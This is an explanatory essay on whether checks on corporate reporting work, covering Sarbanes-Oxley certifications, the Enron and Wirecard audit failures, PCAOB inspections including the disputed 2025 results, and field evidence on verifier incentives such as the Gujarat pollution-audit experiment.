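Because a chief executive cannot personally check 10,000 sales, Section 302 makes the signing officers responsible for controls that bring them important information from the rest of the company. Many companies meet this duty partly through sub-certifications, in which managers sign similar statements about their own parts of the business.

At the kitchen equipment company, the sales manager for Germany might confirm that she has reported every side agreement that lets a customer return goods. The German finance manager confirms that the local accounts include those agreements, and the European controller signs for the region after following up any exceptions. The finance chief collects the regional statements before signing for the whole company. Having to confirm may prompt someone to remember an agreement the accountants hadn't been told about.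 If the sales manager lies, investigators have a dated statement with her name on it.

Sub-certification can also become a routine in which everyone signs because the person below has signed. It gives the chief executive some protection, since clean statements from subordinates are evidence that he or she did not know of a fraud. A signature also doesn't prove that the signer did any work. Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* describes an SEC complaint alleging that a chief executive signed a filing and its certificate without reading either.

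### Prosecuting a false signature

HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Two former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty in 2003 to offences including breaking the new certification rules. Later that year, a grand jury indicted the founder and former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, on charges including three violations of section 906. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against Scrushy. His lawyers argued that these subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in June 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count it considered.

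Scrushy's prosecution was the first attempt to convict a chief executive under section 906, according to New England Biz Law Update (2005). His signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reported one view that the charge was "just another variation on the basic charge the CEO committed fraud". Litigators told the paper that a jury like the one that convicted WorldCom's Bernard Ebbers would probably have added a guilty verdict on false certification. On this view, a section 906 charge is likely to succeed only where the fraud charges would succeed anyway. Civil cases require less proof. In 2009, in a suit that shareholders had brought on HealthSouth's behalf, an Alabama judge held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay the company about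 $2.9 billion.

Prosecutors seem to have used section 906 rarely since then. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), a law firm's blog post, criticizes the government for not using it in a decade, a slight exaggeration given the HealthSouth guilty pleas. The post cites The Wall Street Journal's explanation that the government began to doubt it could win complicated financial cases after a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns hedge-fund managers in 2009.

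The SEC can enforce section 302 without proving a crime, but it has rarely done so. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) call its enforcement against the heads of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent". According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. It brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. Most of the certification cases concerned small companies, and the charge usually accompanied a fraud claim. The SEC has apparently brought only one case for knowing false certification by itself, and none for negligence, although the rule covers both.

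A low count could mean that the threat deters officers from signing false reports. But large companies have also had to correct their accounts, and Steinberg and Steinberg see the pattern as a deliberate choice by the SEC to spare senior executives.

### Did investors believe the signatures?

Economists could measure this in the summer of 2002. On June 27, a month before the Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to certify their recent accounts, in most cases by August 14. If investors learned something new from a certification, a company's share price should have moved when it filed one or missed the deadline.

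*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined 688 of these companies and found no significant reaction in either case. Only a handful had failed to certify, and investors already knew that most of those were in financial trouble or had unreliable accounts. Bruce Haslem told Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad," and concluded that certification imposed a cost without much benefit.

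Other economists studied the same order and disagreed. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports that shares of companies that certified their accounts rose on average by more than market movements would predict. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found a gain of 0.3 to 0.6 percent beyond market movements on the day of certification among 42 banking companies. The gain was larger at banks whose business was harder for outsiders to understand, so a signature may be worth more when investors know less about a company. But the gain came mainly from banks that signed before the deadline, and Hirtle asked whether it would last once signing became routine.

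Signing early is partly a choice, so it can help separate honest companies from dishonest ones in a way that a universal duty can't. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose officers certified voluntarily were less likely to use accounting discretion to push up reported profits. It suggests that compulsory certification may make the remaining companies more credible. The finding doesn't easily support this, because careful companies may have been more willing to sign.

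All the studies of the 2002 order measured, over a few days, what investors learned from a signature, so they could not show whether executives who expected to sign every quarter would ask harder questions and fix weak procedures.

### Are the better controls worth the cost?

Defenders of the Act attribute much of its value to those procedures. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, listed an early warning system among the Act's benefits in testimony to Congress, along with effects on restatements (published corrections to earlier accounts) and on the quality of reporting (Cunningham, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, 2025). Several members of company audit committees told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, that the auditor's review under section 404(b) brought rigour and discipline to internal controls.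 GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) also cites a survey of 14 biotechnology executives, who thought the review improved their controls but helped less with detecting fraud. These insiders may know best how their procedures changed, but they can't easily tell what would have happened without the law.

The figures on restatements are harder to interpret. GAO looked at 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, and in 93 of them managers admitted that their controls were ineffective. The association is strong but partly circular, because a company that has just had to correct its accounts can hardly claim that its controls worked.

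Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares are exempt from the auditor's review required by section 404(b), as are some with low revenue and many that have recently gone public. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5 percent of the smaller exempt companies and 4 percent of the exempt newcomers made material restatements each year. Among companies that had the review, the rate was 2.7 percent for mid-sized companies and 1.5 percent for the largest. Size and age could explain much of this pattern, so it gives little support to the claim that the auditor's review by itself prevents errors.

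The auditor's review of controls also does not reliably give early warning of misstatements. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts. Auditors had given an adverse opinion on controls at 34 percent of them during the period of the misstatements or the year before. At the other 66 percent, auditors had approved the controls and changed their opinion only after the problem became public.

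Costs are easier to find, though companies rarely separate section 404 work from other spending. When companies in GAO's sample lost their exemption, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, companies with one location spent about $700,000 a year on internal compliance work, and those with ten or more about $1.6 million. Small companies pay less in total than large ones but more in proportion to their assets. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours their company's auditor spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Allen (2025) told Congress that the Act also has indirect costs that don't depend on a company's size, so exempting small companies may not remove them.

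Compliance may also affect whom a company holds responsible when something goes wrong. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared similar companies on either side of the section 404 exemption. After the Act, exempt companies became more likely to replace their chief executive following a restatement, and companies that had to comply became less likely to. This may be because a company with officially tested controls can point to them to win back trust, while an exempt company has to make a more visible change.

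The SEC wants to require the auditor's review at fewer companies. In May 2026 it proposed to keep section 404(b) only for companies in the largest category and to raise that category's threshold from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion (Soyoung Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). The SEC estimates that about 60 percent of the companies now covered would become exempt, a figure the Center for Audit Quality cites in defending the review. Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that about 81 percent of the US companies in the SEC's analysis would then need no auditor's opinion on their controls, and that Congress had meant the exemption for new companies to be temporary (2026). Executives at the exempt companies would still sign their certificates and report on their own controls, but the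 law would no longer require an outsider to test that report.

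## Why did auditors miss large frauds, and who checks the auditors?

An auditor can miss a fraud because the company hides the evidence, because the auditor has the evidence and doesn't act on it, or because the auditor has its own reasons to accept the client's version. The mix of these causes differed between Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and the German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in 2020.

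### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by placing them in separate entities. Under the rules then, it could leave an entity out only if outside investors had put in at least 3 percent of the capital and stood to lose it. One entity, Chewco, failed this test because Barclays Bank had lent most of the supposed outside stake and a side agreement set aside $6.6 million in cash to protect the bank. In December 2001, Joseph Berardino, chief executive of Enron's auditor Arthur Andersen, told Congress that Enron had withheld this agreement from the auditors.

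Andersen knew far more about the Raptors, four entities that Enron set up in 2000. They promised to cover losses on Enron's investments, but their backing was mostly Enron's own shares, so they could pay only while the share price held up. William Powers, who led an inquiry for Enron's board, reported that the Raptors had kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's results in little more than a year. Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that settled difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's accounting. The audit team in Houston overruled him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained.

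Andersen had also given way on simpler questions. It proposed $51 million of corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts, and Enron refused to make them. Enron reported a profit of only $105 million that year, but Andersen called the errors immaterial because it compared them with Enron's earnings in a more normal year.

The fees gave Andersen a reason to accommodate Enron. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other work outside the audit. Powers found that Andersen had also billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the partnerships behind the Raptors, so it was auditing deals it had helped arrange. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Nobody can show that any one judgement would have been different without the money, but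 Congress thought the conflict serious enough to ban auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, which it did in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents in the autumn of 2001 as the SEC began to investigate. Prosecutors indicted the whole firm in March 2002, clients left, and a jury convicted it of obstruction in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then little remained of a firm that had employed about 85,000 people. Andersen's collapse left only four firms big enough to audit the largest companies, which makes it hard for any government to threaten one of them with closure.

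### Wirecard and EY

Wirecard said much of its profit came from partner companies in Asia that processed payments on its behalf. The partners' commissions supposedly went into bank accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard. A company that invents profits normally lacks the cash to match them, but these accounts appeared to hold that cash, so checking that it existed was also a way to check the profits.

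The German arm of Ernst & Young (EY) approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank, OCBC, to confirm directly the balances of up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard. When EY pressed for proof of the 2019 balances, by then supposedly at two banks in the Philippines, both banks said the documents were false. EY refused to sign the accounts on June 18, 2020, because €1.9 billion was missing. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

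Chewco's client had hidden a private agreement from the auditor, whereas the decisive evidence at Wirecard was a bank's answer to a question that the auditor, EY, could have asked years earlier. EY said that it had faced an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. Forged documents do make an auditor's work much harder, but direct confirmation from the bank is meant to guard against them.

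EY also had warnings of possible fraud at Wirecard. One of its employees raised concerns in 2016, and its fraud specialists looked into allegations about Wirecard's Indian business, but their inquiry stopped in 2018 without resolving them. The Financial Times had published detailed allegations by early 2019. Martin Wambach, who investigated the audits for the German parliament, concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud and had relied on executives' word on important questions. Critics have put less emphasis on consulting income in this case than in Enron's, and there is clearer evidence that EY's auditors were not sceptical enough than that money influenced their opinion.

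In April 2023, Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 for breaches of duty in the audits of 2016 to 2018. It also fined five individual auditors and barred EY for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. EY could keep its existing clients, so the penalty was far milder than Andersen's.

### The expectation gap

After a company collapses, the public asks why the auditors did not find the fraud. The auditors reply that an audit offers reasonable assurance and cannot find every fraud. Accountants call the difference between what people expect of an audit and what they get the *expectation gap*.

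In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter used surveys in New Zealand to divide the gap into three parts. She attributed 16 percent of it to auditors who fall short of existing standards, 50 percent to duties that the public could reasonably expect but the standards did not require, and 34 percent to unreasonable expectations. By this division, EY's failure to write to the bank was poor performance, but expecting auditors to detect every well-organized forgery would be unreasonable. The profession's standard reply is therefore a fair answer to some critics, but it doesn't excuse an auditor who skipped routine work.

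Auditors find some frauds, but not most. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Auditors exposed about 10 percent of them, employees 17 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed each other. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a clean report, which Andersen announced in January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system for auditors of listed companies with inspections by the PCAOB, a nonprofit body that the SEC oversees.

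A firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a company listed in the United States, even if the firm is based abroad. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. In 2025 its staff inspected 143 firms and parts of 780 audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

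PCAOB inspectors pick most audits for review because the audits look risky. Of the 64 Deloitte audits reviewed in 2025, inspectors chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose four to examine topics such as work sent to offshore service centres. Inspectors read only part of each file, usually the difficult part. The PCAOB warns that the selection is not a representative sample of a firm's work. Its inspectors also have no direct access to the audited company's managers or books, so they check whether the auditor did enough work and often cannot tell whether the accounts are right.

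The PCAOB puts its most serious findings in Part I.A of the public report. A Part I.A deficiency means that, in the PCAOB's view, the firm signed its opinion without obtaining "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to support it. A firm's deficiency rate is the share of its inspected audits with at least one such finding. The report identifies clients only by letter, such as "Issuer A", so investors can't learn from it that their company's audit fell short.

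Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's system of quality control, such as its training or supervision. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids the PCAOB from publishing these criticisms unless the firm fails to fix them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix the weaknesses, and it is less likely to fight every criticism because those it resolves in time stay secret. Some firms miss the deadline, and on September 1, 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released previously secret parts of two reports for this reason.

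Lennox and Pittman found in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that audit firms' market shares had responded to the old peer reviews but did not respond to PCAOB reports. They suggested that clients learned less once the overall judgement on a firm's quality control was kept private.

### How KPMG got the inspection list

Inspections also depend on the firm not knowing which audits the inspectors will choose. Inspectors had faulted about half of the KPMG audits they reviewed in 2013 and 2014, and the firm was under pressure to improve. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Others at the PCAOB later gave KPMG the lists of its audits due for inspection in 2016 and 2017.

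At the time, auditors had 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling their files. In 2016, KPMG used part of this period to re-examine audits on the list and strengthen the paperwork before inspectors arrived. A partner exposed the scheme in February 2017 by reporting a tip she had received that inspectors would review her audit. The SEC and federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for the scheme and for cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

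KPMG's extra work may have improved a few files, but it would have made them less representative of the firm's other work. Any checker that hires from the industry it inspects, and whose staff hope to return there, runs the same risk of a leak.

### Do the inspections improve audits?

DeFond and Lennox reported in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left had worse records on average than those that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a client might fail.

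Some foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out, so researchers could compare auditors of US-listed companies who could expect an inspection with those who could not. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a company might not survive and reported more material weaknesses in controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries that refused access may differ in other ways, but this comparison is better than a simple before-and-after one.

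In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett tested whether investors trusted companies' reported profits more after inspections of their auditors began. If they did, a surprise in those profits should move the share price more. Inspections began at different times for different auditors, and the price response grew after they started. The price response measures trust rather than accuracy, but together with the evidence on auditors' behaviour, it makes a good case that the early inspections were worth having. None of these studies shows how well the programme works today.

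### The dispute over the 2025 results

On August 13, 2026, the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the six largest audit firms in the United States. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the combined Part I.A rate for the four biggest (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 8 percent, down from 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2023.

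| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The auditors' overseer, the PCAOB, had also changed. SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed out its chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025, and the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, as the new chair in January 2026 (Soyoung Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). Between those dates, the board cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 percent (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*).

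George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the firms improved so much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that random variation would produce a fall as large as EY's about once in 6,000 times, and one as large as the combined fall about once in 14,000. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the combined rate would have been 17 percent, or 14 percent using the trend since 2023.

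The calculation makes luck a very poor explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or the mix of audits became easier. Rates have also been low before. The combined rate was 12 percent in 2020 (Ho 2025, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*), and PwC's was 3.6 percent in 2021 (Brasseur 2024). So 8 percent is surprising mainly because the rate fell so quickly.

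Kramer's other evidence is the dates on the reports. The four reports for 2024 all bore the same date, but those for 2025 are dated May 21 for Deloitte and KPMG, June 12 for PwC and July 22 for EY. A firm may challenge draft findings before the PCAOB, and then ask the SEC to review the final ones. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings. An SEC review seems less likely, because the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report during the review. The post also quotes a law firm's advice that there has "never been a better time" to challenge findings. Kramer admits that this explanation is speculation about a secret process.

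The timing of the improvement suggests that the new board did not produce most of it. George Botic, then acting chair, said on September 25, 2025, that preliminary rates for the six largest firms were falling. Six days later, EY forecast a rate below 10 percent (Bloomberg Government, *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results*, 2025). The new chair did not take office until February 2026. A rate below 10 percent allows at most six deficient audits out of 64, and the final report listed three. Even if the new board removed three from EY's total, restoring them would raise the Big Four's combined rate only from 8 to 9 percent. The forecast doesn't rule out that inspectors became more lenient during 2025, after Williams left or while Congress was debating whether to abolish the PCAOB.

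EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Its Americas assurance technology chief, Richard Jackson, told CFO Dive that the firm had standardized its audits and cut unnecessary steps, and that its newest AI tools came too late to affect the 2025 results. EY also had a net loss of 101 listed audit clients between January 2023 and June 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by professorelam (2025) in *EY's AuditClean Up*, and an executive said the firm had deliberately shrunk its list to improve quality. Dropping difficult clients can lower a firm's deficiency rate even if its remaining audits don't improve.

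The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) presents the profession's view that the firms are making real progress and that a deficiency rarely means the accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six firms led to a restatement. Thirty-nine of the audits had a Part I.A deficiency, so at most one of those 39 led to a restatement. But the inspectors can't examine the clients' books, so they are poorly placed to discover whether the other 38 sets of accounts were right.

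Results elsewhere don't settle the matter. The rate for all inspected firms fell from 38 to 23 percent, and among annually inspected mid-sized American firms outside the global networks it fell from 52 to 18 percent. The drop at mid-sized firms weakens the theory that the PCAOB favoured only the biggest firms. It also weakens EY's account, since their rate fell without a billion-dollar programme. At foreign members of the global networks the rate rose slightly, from 24 to 26 percent, so any leniency was not uniform. Regulators worldwide also reported slightly more audits with problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

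The largest firms probably did improve, though the published rates may overstate by how much. In October 2026, Logothetis told Jha that the PCAOB was still working out what had caused the results. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would test Kramer's theory, but the drafts are confidential by law. Kramer points out that the audit committees of client companies can ask their auditors for them, and that Congress could probably demand them.

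### A lighter overseer

The evidence of a softer approach is clearer in enforcement. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before Williams left and only five under the acting chair, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). The cases completed under Williams accounted for over 98 percent of the $17.6 million in penalties. Some of the drop may reflect an interim leader's reluctance to start new cases.

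In June 2026 the new board proposed to drop a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It voted in September to ease the quality-control standard, and the SEC approved the changes in time for the standard to take effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its proposed 2027 budget, which needs the SEC's approval, is lower again, at $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

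The PCAOB now wants inspectors to focus on each firm's system of quality control instead of faults in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A good system should improve every audit a firm does, including the many that inspectors never review. But the PCAOB publishes its findings about individual audits, while it keeps its criticisms of quality control secret for at least a year. Unless it finds another way to report what it learns, outsiders could know less about the auditors than they do now.

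## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

The PCAOB inspects audit firms, but companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them. Companies also choose and pay the verifiers for many factory audits, credit ratings and product certificates. Even without a bribe or threat, these verifiers have a reason to avoid reporting bad news, because the client may hire someone else next year.

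Verifiers also have reasons to be honest. If a false report comes to light, the verifier may lose other clients, its licence or a lawsuit. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, describes the argument that a rating agency depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee is worth risking it. But it also cites evidence that ratings vary with who pays.

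A simple calculation helps to show when the risk of scandal should outweigh an audit firm's wish to keep a client. Suppose a scandal would cost the firm $30 million in lost clients and damages. If a client that pays $1 million a year will leave unless the firm approves a false statement, the firm does better to refuse as long as the chance of exposure is above 1 in 30. If the client pays $10 million, the chance must be above 1 in 3. The partner in charge of that client may have more to lose from its departure than the firm does.

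This assumes that a reputation for honesty attracts clients. A company that wants to raise money may well prefer a respected auditor, because investors would doubt accounts signed by a careless one. But a factory that only needs a certificate to satisfy a regulator would rather have a lenient auditor. A reputation for leniency then wins business, and more competition makes the problem worse.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

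The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a yearly report to the regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.

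Plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one as a control group. The new system had four parts:

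- *Random assignment:* the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- *Central payment:* auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- *Back-checks:* staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
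- *Accuracy bonuses:* in the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some of the control plants without warning the auditors. For particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The researchers found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

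Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, which brought the share of these false reports down to about 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent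 of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, which may explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

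### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't be used to isolate the effect of who chooses and pays the checker. The researchers had too few plants to test random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses separately, so every plant in the new system got all four. When the bonuses began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomize their timing, so something else might have changed too.

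Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still make up the readings. With back-checks alone, an auditor could still win clients by being lenient. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little could not afford to take the samples.

They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution controls, and tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over time. Another limit is that pollution is unusually easy to check twice, because two competent engineers should get similar readings from the same chimney. Reviewers of a company's safety culture might honestly disagree.

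### Garages that test their customers' cars

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and sets the price of a test. When Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied the market in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), the price was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't attract drivers with a cheaper test, but they can offer a better chance of passing. Most also sell repairs, and servicing one car can bring in more than $2,000 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

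Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in a garage's pass rate. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so of the cars that should have failed, about one in 100 passed because of each additional competitor. The first competitor seemed to have about three times this effect.

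Two patterns suggest that garages in crowded areas passed more cars because they were cheating to keep customers, and not because they differed in other ways, such as the cars they saw. Testing stations that served only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police department or an electricity company, did not pass more cars when more garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on results for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to manipulate.

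In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The risk of losing a licence may have restrained some garages, but it did not fully offset the incentive to win repeat business.

### Factory audits for global brands

Clothing, toy and electronics brands often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and use private auditors to check compliance. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. The factory's emergency exits were locked and its windows were barred.

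*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. It compared audits of the same factory over time, and allowed for the fact that later audits tend to find fewer violations as factories fix their problems. The average audit found 6.5 violations. When the supplier or its agent paid, auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations than when the brand paid.

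Audit teams also reported more violations when their longest-serving member had more experience, though each additional year added less. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so it would take about four courses to offset the effect of having the supplier pay. Postgraduate degrees made no clear difference. Teams of both men and women reported 7 percent more violations than all-male teams.

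Nobody re-inspected these factories, so the true number of violations is unknown. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and the auditing company's staff told Short and colleagues that the decision did not depend on a factory's record. This makes it less likely that suppliers paid for audits when they felt well prepared. The effect of payment is therefore probably real, though much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat.

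### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will not repay. Investors originally paid for the grades. John Moody sold the first securities ratings in a printed volume in 1909 (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, *The Value of Ratings*, 2024). Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid both agencies, the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

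Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than those paid by investors. An issuer can give its agency private information, so S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, when investors still paid for its ratings.

It is harder to defend the ratings of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and divide the payments into slices of different risk. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of a leading agency's own model. On average, the slice with the top AAA rating was 12.1 percent larger than the model implied. CDOs with larger adjustments to the model's results were later downgraded more severely, so the adjustments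 probably did not reflect good judgement. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies adjusted their results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

Reputation should have kept ratings sound, since Moody's and S&P were well known and had a great deal to lose. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that reputation does have this effect, and that regulators probably distorted ratings more by relying on them in banking rules than issuers did by paying for them. The two explanations are compatible. A bank that needs a AAA label to satisfy a rule has less reason to care whether the label is accurate, much like a plant in Gujarat that needs an audit report.

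### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Part of the successful package in Gujarat; nobody has tested it alone there | The company may get a verifier who does not know its business |
| Pooled fees | Also part of the Gujarat package; factory auditors report more when the supplier does not pay | Someone must set the fee and collect the money |
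| Fixed terms that the client cannot end early | Little direct evidence | The company is stuck with a poor verifier until the term ends |
| Rotation | Returning factory auditors report 4 percent fewer violations; Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | The new verifier has to learn about the client |
| Ban on selling other services | New York garages were lenient to keep repair customers, but nobody tested a ban | The client must pay a second firm for advice, and the audit fee remains a conflict |
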